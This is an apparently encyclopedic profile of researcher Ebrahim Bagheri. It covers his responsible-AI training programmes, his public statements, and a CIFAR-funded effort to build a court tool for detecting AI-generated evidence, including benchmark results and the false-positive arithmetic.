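Zihayat still works on fairness in search at Toronto Metropolitan. He became Canada Research Chair in Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence in 2025, according to the university's *Can AI be fair?* (2026).

### The Responsible AI training programme

The training programme extended Bagheri's interest in responsible AI well beyond search. It received 1.65 million dollars from NSERC's CREATE programme, which funds multi-year training schemes for students and young researchers. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Ryerson to lead collaborative six-year program in responsible development of artificial intelligence* (2021) gives 1 September 2021 as the launch date.

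Bagheri led the programme with ten co-principal investigators from five universities. Faezeh Ensan, Qinmin (Vivian) Hu and Frauke Zeller were at Ryerson, and Benjamin Fung, Zack Marshall and Reihaneh Rabbany were at McGill. Robin Cohen and Maura Grossman, who later worked with Bagheri on AI-generated evidence in courts, were at Waterloo. Sébastien Gambs was at the Université du Québec à Montréal, and Joanna Redden was at Western University.

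The programme has three streams, covering AI in government, industry, and community or civil society. Its plan included online courses on subjects such as law, disinformation and the future of work, and summer and autumn institutes lasting several days. At the institutes, students would work with mentors from partner organisations on a specific problem. Redden told Yin (2021), in *Major funding secured for responsible-use AI program and Aging in Data*, that one purpose was to teach students how uses of AI had gone wrong, so they could avoid the same mistakes.

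The university planned more than 180 "learning opportunities" over six years. That isn't necessarily 180 graduates, since one student might take up several and undergraduates could take part through research. Yin calls the programme the first of its kind in Canada, while Bagheri called it one of the first.

Toronto Metropolitan University's undated *Our People* page for the programme lists collaborators from IBM, Microsoft, Thales, the National Research Council and the federal Treasury Board. It also mentions a committee that sets the standards for judging the programme's performance. The page names Bagheri as the contact for prospective collaborators, but he has since moved to the University of Toronto, so it may not show who runs the programme now. The programme's six years end in 2027, and a final count of trainees would come after that.

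### Public statements

When the university announced the programme on 10 June 2021, Bagheri said AI researchers should think about "what you should be doing with technology", not only about what they can do with it. He hoped the next generation of researchers would be more aware of responsible use.

In 2023 he appeared on the business channel BNN Bloomberg to discuss new federal guidelines for public servants who use AI. According to LS3's *Interview with Bloomberg*, he considered the guidelines important but also raised the problem that some of the data used to train generative AI has unknown origins. His laboratory posted the interview on 18 September 2023 under the headline "Regulation is a must within the AI space". The accompanying summary doesn't attribute those words to him, so they are weak evidence of how much regulation he wanted, or what kind.

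He also recorded an episode of WealthChat, a podcast by the technology company CGI, in August 2023. The other guest was Naimul Khan, a Toronto Metropolitan professor who works on extended reality. In *Is "Artificial" Intelligence our good friend or our greatest adversary?*, Rossi (2024) summarises their views jointly without quoting either of them, so it is unclear who made each point.

In Rossi's account, Bagheri and Khan say that adopting AI isn't valuable in itself and that using technology to solve social and economic problems usually makes them worse. They criticise aggressive marketing and the use of AI to tell people what to do instead of helping them. They also argue that people can't meaningfully consent to an AI tool unless it is transparent, and that opaque tools can hide social biases. They propose that computer scientists work with people in other fields. Rossi attributes one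 example to Bagheri alone, ethics training at his Responsible AI lab that relies on open discussion between computer scientists and social scientists.

Some of these views are hard to reconcile with Bagheri's other work. Retraining a search engine to show fewer stereotypes is a technical response to a social problem, although he could reply that the search engine is part of the problem. The point about consent is harder to reconcile with his earlier use of social media posts in the Warranty Life project.

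Bagheri also discussed AI's uses, ethics and risks with Rosa van den Beemt of BMO Global Asset Management in a two-part episode of the podcast Sustainability Leaders. BMO's page is undated but calls him a professor at Toronto Metropolitan University, so it dates from 2022 or later. In the one remark BMO quotes, he says people are excited about AI because machines learn from historical data and no longer need "humans' explicit instructions".

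The written accounts of these appearances don't mention catastrophic risk, a pause in AI development, or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). But these accounts are brief summaries, and the BMO recordings alone last about 43 minutes, so the accounts don't show whether he has a position on any of these questions.

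## What does he do at the University of Toronto?

Bagheri joined the University of Toronto on 1 January 2025. Its Faculty of Information had announced his appointment as an associate professor in 2024, and the university now lists him as a full professor. Some outdated pages at Toronto Metropolitan University still describe him as a professor there. He no longer holds either of his research chairs.

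His second affiliation at the university is with the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies technology's effects on society. The institute's *New cohort of SRI faculty affiliates and postdocs announced for 2025* names him among eight new affiliates.

According to his CIFAR biography, a central focus of his current research is retrieval-augmented generation. To make a language model's answers more accurate, software searches a collection for relevant documents and passes them to the model, which bases its answers on them. His best-documented project since the move deals with people who use AI to deceive.

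### A tool for the courts

Bagheri co-directs a team that is building a tool to help courts spot synthetic evidence, which is photographs, recordings or documents that AI has altered or made up. CIFAR calls the team a Solution Network, its name for a group it funds to build a working tool for a stated AI problem.

Brooks (2025) reports in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* that the network will receive $700,000 over two years. The money comes through the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched in November 2024 with $50 million. CIFAR runs the programme and announced its first two networks in November 2025. The other network works on language models that mistake Nigerian Pidgin English for offensive language.

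Bagheri's co-director is Maura Grossman, who was already an investigator in his 2021 training programme. She is a computer science professor at the University of Waterloo and also teaches at Osgoode Hall Law School. In 2006, as a practising lawyer, she had to find the few relevant messages among millions of emails. She told Wilbur (2026), in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*, that machine learning did this better than lawyers who read every message. Finding those messages is an information retrieval problem, so her background is closer to Bagheri's than their job titles suggest.

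The other members come from law, media studies and computer science. Karen Eltis, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, co-wrote the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines on AI, according to the University of Ottawa's *AI and Justice*. Jacquelyn Burkell teaches information and media studies at Western University. Yuntian Deng of Waterloo and Vered Shwartz of the University of British Columbia (UBC) are computer scientists. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* also lists Mathias Lécuyer of UBC, who wasn't one of the six members at the launch.

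People forged evidence long before AI. Bagheri told Brooks that the difference now is that "you can do this at scale and at convenience", whereas a convincing forgery used to take a lot of time and money. Checking an exhibit is still expensive. Grossman argues that courts can't bring in an expert every time somebody offers a video in a family dispute or a small claim.

The team therefore plans a free, open-source tool for judges, court staff and people who represent themselves. CIFAR wants it to "support — not supplant — human judgment". An advisory board of judges and organisations that help self-represented litigants is guiding the work.

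Grossman and Paul Grimm, a former US judge, distinguish between two situations. In the first, everyone knows that AI produced an exhibit, such as a virtual reconstruction of a crime scene, and the dispute is about whether the method is reliable. Courts already have rules for judging such scientific evidence. In the second, which is harder, one side presents a video as genuine and the person in it says they were never there. The network's tool is supposed to help with this second problem.

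In paNOW's *Real or fake?* (2025), Grossman describes the existing commercial tools as opaque and largely unreliable, with frequent false positives and a bias against non-native English speakers. She wants the new tool to give a confidence score and the reasons for it, such as an inconsistent shadow or a suspicious time stamp in the file. A judge can look at the shadow and decide whether the reason makes sense, but can do very little with a score alone.

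The team doesn't expect its tool to catch every fake. According to Grossman, people who bring AI-generated videos to family court make them with their phones and free programs, so a tool that caught only those fakes would still be useful. Shwartz said in UBC's *AI in the law* (2026) that the tool won't be completely accurate but will improve on "almost nothing", and might deter some people from trying to use fakes.

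Maintaining the tool after the two-year grant ends is a more awkward problem. Deng compares the work to hitting a moving target, because image generators keep improving. Grossman expects a "minimum viable product" by the end of the grant and has already considered looking for other funding. Without updates, the open-source tool would probably become less accurate with each new generation of fakes, but courts might keep trusting it.

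### Collecting the existing detectors

Shwartz said the network hoped to combine several detection tools into one. To do that, the team first needed a way to compare them. Researchers usually release each detector with its own code, test data and scoring rules, so reported accuracies may not be comparable.

Bagheri is a co-author of *DetectZoo* (Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues, 2026), whose other co-authors include Grossman, Shwartz and Deng. It presents a free software package that combines 22 datasets with 61 detectors, 36 for text and the rest for images or audio. A user gives a detector a passage, picture or recording and gets back a label, a score and a level of confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues stress that their contribution is to make existing ways of detecting fakes easier to use and test, not to invent a new one.

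Many of the text detectors work by looking for predictable words, which language models favour. They use another language model to estimate each word's probability, and treat consistently high probabilities as a sign of machine writing. A person writing in a second language may also stick to common words, which could explain the bias that Grossman mentions. Other detectors change a few words and measure how far the probability of the passage falls, because it usually falls further for machine-written text than for human writing.

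Some image detectors look for patterns that generators leave in the pixels. Others compress a picture and rebuild it with part of an image generator, then measure what changed. A picture that the generator can rebuild almost perfectly is more likely to have come from a similar system.

These methods estimate where something came from, not whether it is true, so they could flag an accurate court filing that a lawyer wrote with a chatbot and miss a false receipt that a forger typed by hand. This matters because the network also wants to deal with filings that cite cases a language model has invented. Looking up each citation would be a more direct test than estimating who wrote the text, and it would be closer to Bagheri's own work on search.

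### How well do they work on court photographs?

*A Benchmark & Dataset for Detecting AI-Manipulated Visual Evidence*, a paper by Kelly McConvey, Ebrahimi and colleagues for a November 2026 conference, presents a collection of fake images like those a court might see. Most earlier collections focus on faces or older editing methods. A court is more likely to see a photograph of a damaged car, in which the important change may cover a small part of the picture. McConvey is a researcher at the University of Toronto, and all the network's members except Lécuyer are co-authors.

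The collection has 1,505 images, of which 720 are authentic and 785 are fake. They are surveillance images, dashcam stills and ordinary consumer photographs. McConvey and colleagues made the fakes with current image generators from OpenAI, Google and Adobe, mostly in ways open to somebody with no special skill. They made three levels of change:

- 349 images have different scene conditions, such as snow on a road that was clear.
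- 301 have a significant detail added, removed or altered, such as a person, a road sign or a dent.
- 135 are complete inventions with no original photograph behind them.

They then ran four publicly available detectors from DetectZoo on every image with default settings. The false positive rate is the share of authentic items that a detector wrongly marks as fake. The last column below applies their results to an imaginary set of 1,000 exhibits, of which 100 are fake.

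| Detector | Fakes caught | False positive rate | Exhibits flagged out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3 | 46.9% | 22.4% | 47 fake, 202 genuine |
| univfd | 33.6% | 16.8% | 34 fake, 151 genuine |
| drct | 23.8% | 14.1% | 24 fake, 127 genuine |
| cnnspot | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0 fake, 3 genuine |

Even d3, the best of the four, would flag about four genuine exhibits for every fake. The probability that an exhibit is fake, given that d3 has flagged it, is

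$$\frac{0.469 \times 0.1}{0.469 \times 0.1 + 0.224 \times 0.9} \approx 0.19.$$

A judge who knew nothing else would put the chance of a fake at 10% before the test. A flag raises it to 19%, and a clean result lowers it to about 7%. Neither result is much use for deciding a case. In the test collection, about 70% of the images that d3 flagged were fake, but only because more than half the collection was fake. Nobody knows the true proportion in court. If it were 1%, d3 would flag about 5 fake and 222 genuine exhibits out of 1,000.

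False positives are especially harmful here. McConvey and colleagues point out that people can now dismiss real evidence by claiming that AI made it, an advantage that legal scholars call the "liar's dividend". A detector that wrongly flagged a genuine photograph would make that claim more believable.

Changing the threshold wouldn't solve this, because a stricter one would produce fewer false positives but miss more fakes. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers measure how often a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random authentic image. Guessing would achieve 50%, and d3 achieves 67%. The other three achieve 62% to 64%, not far behind d3, although McConvey and colleagues describe them as close to chance. The main problem with cnnspot may be its threshold, since it ranks the images about as well as the others but flags almost none of them.

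The results also varied with the type of photograph. By the same measure, d3 scored 78% on consumer photographs, 69% on surveillance images and 55% on dashcam stills. Carefully made fakes were harder to detect than ordinary ones.

McConvey and colleagues report that d3 caught between 46% and 71% of fakes, depending on the generator. The overall rate could be 47% only if nearly all the fakes came from generators at the bottom of that range, so the range and the overall rate may not measure quite the same thing.

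The benchmark makes Grossman's more modest goal look harder to reach. She hopes to catch the fakes that ordinary people make with easily available software, and most of the fakes in the benchmark are of that kind. Brooks quotes the team as saying that a tool that got "50, 60 or 70 percent of the way" would be real progress. d3 catches 47% of fakes, which by one reading almost meets that standard, but its false positives would make it a bad tool for a court.

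But McConvey and colleagues tested only four of the detectors in DetectZoo and didn't train any of them on this type of image. The low scores are therefore better evidence about today's ready-made detectors than about what the network could eventually build. Grossman told Wilbur that the team plans to train models on matched pairs of real and fake items, and to hold contests in which outsiders try to get forgeries past them.

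McConvey was also the lead author of a companion paper, posted in June 2026, that introduced a collection for detecting AI-generated documents. Bagheri, Grossman, Eltis, Shwartz and Deng were again among the co-authors. Documents need separate treatment because a fake invoice or letter may contain no photograph, and therefore no shadows or camera noise to examine.

### Can several detectors do better than one?

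By October 2026 the network had built a system in which several algorithms vote on whether an item is AI-generated. In *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (Loriggio, 2026), Grossman said it was proving hard to make a tool work as well in real life as it seemed to in the laboratory. She had tried the system on two real cases, and both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. The team has released its image collection and DetectZoo, but in October 2026 it was still working on the court tool.

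Two cases are too few to judge the system by. Failing to reach a verdict also has some merit, since Grossman had asked for a tool that "knows when it's not sure", and a judge is better off with no answer than with a confident wrong one. But if the tool can't reach a verdict on most real exhibits, it will give courts little help.

Voting can reduce errors, but only under certain conditions. Suppose three detectors are each as accurate as d3 and make their mistakes independently. If $p$ is the chance that one of them flags an item, the chance that at least two do is

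$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For authentic images, $p$ is 0.224 and the result is about 0.13, so the false positive rate falls from 22% to 13%. For fakes, $p$ is 0.469 and the result is about 0.45, so the vote catches slightly fewer than one detector does. In the imaginary set of 1,000 exhibits, the vote would flag 45 fakes and 115 genuine items. That is better than the 47 and 202 that one detector would flag, but still not good. If the detectors all make the same mistakes, the vote doesn't help.

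A separate study from Montréal gives some reason to worry about shared mistakes. For *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, showing things like spoiled food, scratched cars and badly delivered parcels. They had each of six image generators make a fake version of every photograph, 1,200 in all, and asked 136 members of the public and four general-purpose AI models to tell real from fake.

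The people were right 64.8% of the time. They did no better than chance on fakes from the two best generators, at 48.5% and 51%. The AI models never called an authentic photograph fake, but they missed most of the harder fakes. They caught an average of 5.9% of the images from one Google generator.

These models therefore fail in the opposite way to d3. If the 100 fakes in the imaginary set all came from that Google generator, a typical model would flag 6 of them and perhaps no genuine exhibits. A flag would then be strong evidence that an image was fake, but a clean result would be almost no evidence that it was genuine, because 94 fakes would also pass. Even the perfect record on authentic photographs needs some caution, because a model that makes no errors on 200 images could still have a true error rate of up to about 1.5%. Across 900 genuine exhibits, that rate would produce 13 or 14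 false accusations, more than twice the number of fakes caught.

The two studies aren't directly comparable because all the Montréal fakes are complete inventions, while most of the fakes in McConvey and colleagues' collection are edits of real photographs. The four AI models also date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

The more useful finding for Bagheri's team is that the four models' errors were strongly correlated, while people's errors were largely unrelated to the models' errors. A vote among the four models would therefore add little. This suggests that a committee should include detectors that work in different ways, and that a person's opinion may add more than another similar model would. It also gives CIFAR a practical reason, in addition to the legal one, to keep human judgment in the process. But on the best fakes, both people and models were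 close to useless, so combining them would not make detection reliable.

Tan and colleagues recommend combining trained human reviewers, AI screening and provenance records, which attach a verifiable history to a file. Grossman is more doubtful that such technical fixes could help soon. She told Wilbur that people can remove watermarks from fake files or add them to genuine ones, and that building a universal standard into every phone and camera would take years.

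### Training health researchers to use AI

Bagheri also leads a new training scheme, Agentic AI for Discovery in Health Sciences (AID4HS), which the Faculty announced in *Training health researchers to use AI* (May 2026). It has 1.65 million dollars from NSERC's CREATE programme, the same amount as his 2021 scheme. It will train researchers to work with AI agents, which the Faculty describes as systems that can help design experiments, generate ideas and combine existing knowledge.

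AID4HS lists Bagheri as its programme director and names ten co-principal investigators from the University of Toronto, McGill University and Polytechnique Montréal. They include Sharon Straus, a specialist in the care of older people, and Golnoosh Farnadi, who studies fairness and privacy in machine learning. An oversight committee includes Joel Martin, chief science officer of the National Research Council, where Bagheri worked after his doctorate.

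The 2021 scheme concentrated on developing AI responsibly, while the new one concentrates on using it for discovery. This doesn't necessarily mean that Bagheri's views have changed. In the 2023 podcast that Rossi summarised, he and Naimul Khan objected to AI that tells people what to do instead of helping them. An AI system that suggests experiments to a scientist is compatible with that view, as long as the scientist can judge the suggestions.

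Bagheri told the Faculty that "AI is beginning to act as a knowledgeable research collaborator", especially in the health sciences. He added that most of the work was still preclinical or at the research stage. Both his examples came from Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses. It had independently arrived at unpublished findings about how bacteria transfer genes, which matters for antibiotic resistance, and had suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The bacterial example is good evidence that the system can produce a correct idea, because researchers already had findings to compare it with. The drug suggestions could be more valuable to patients, but only clinical trials can show whether the drugs work.
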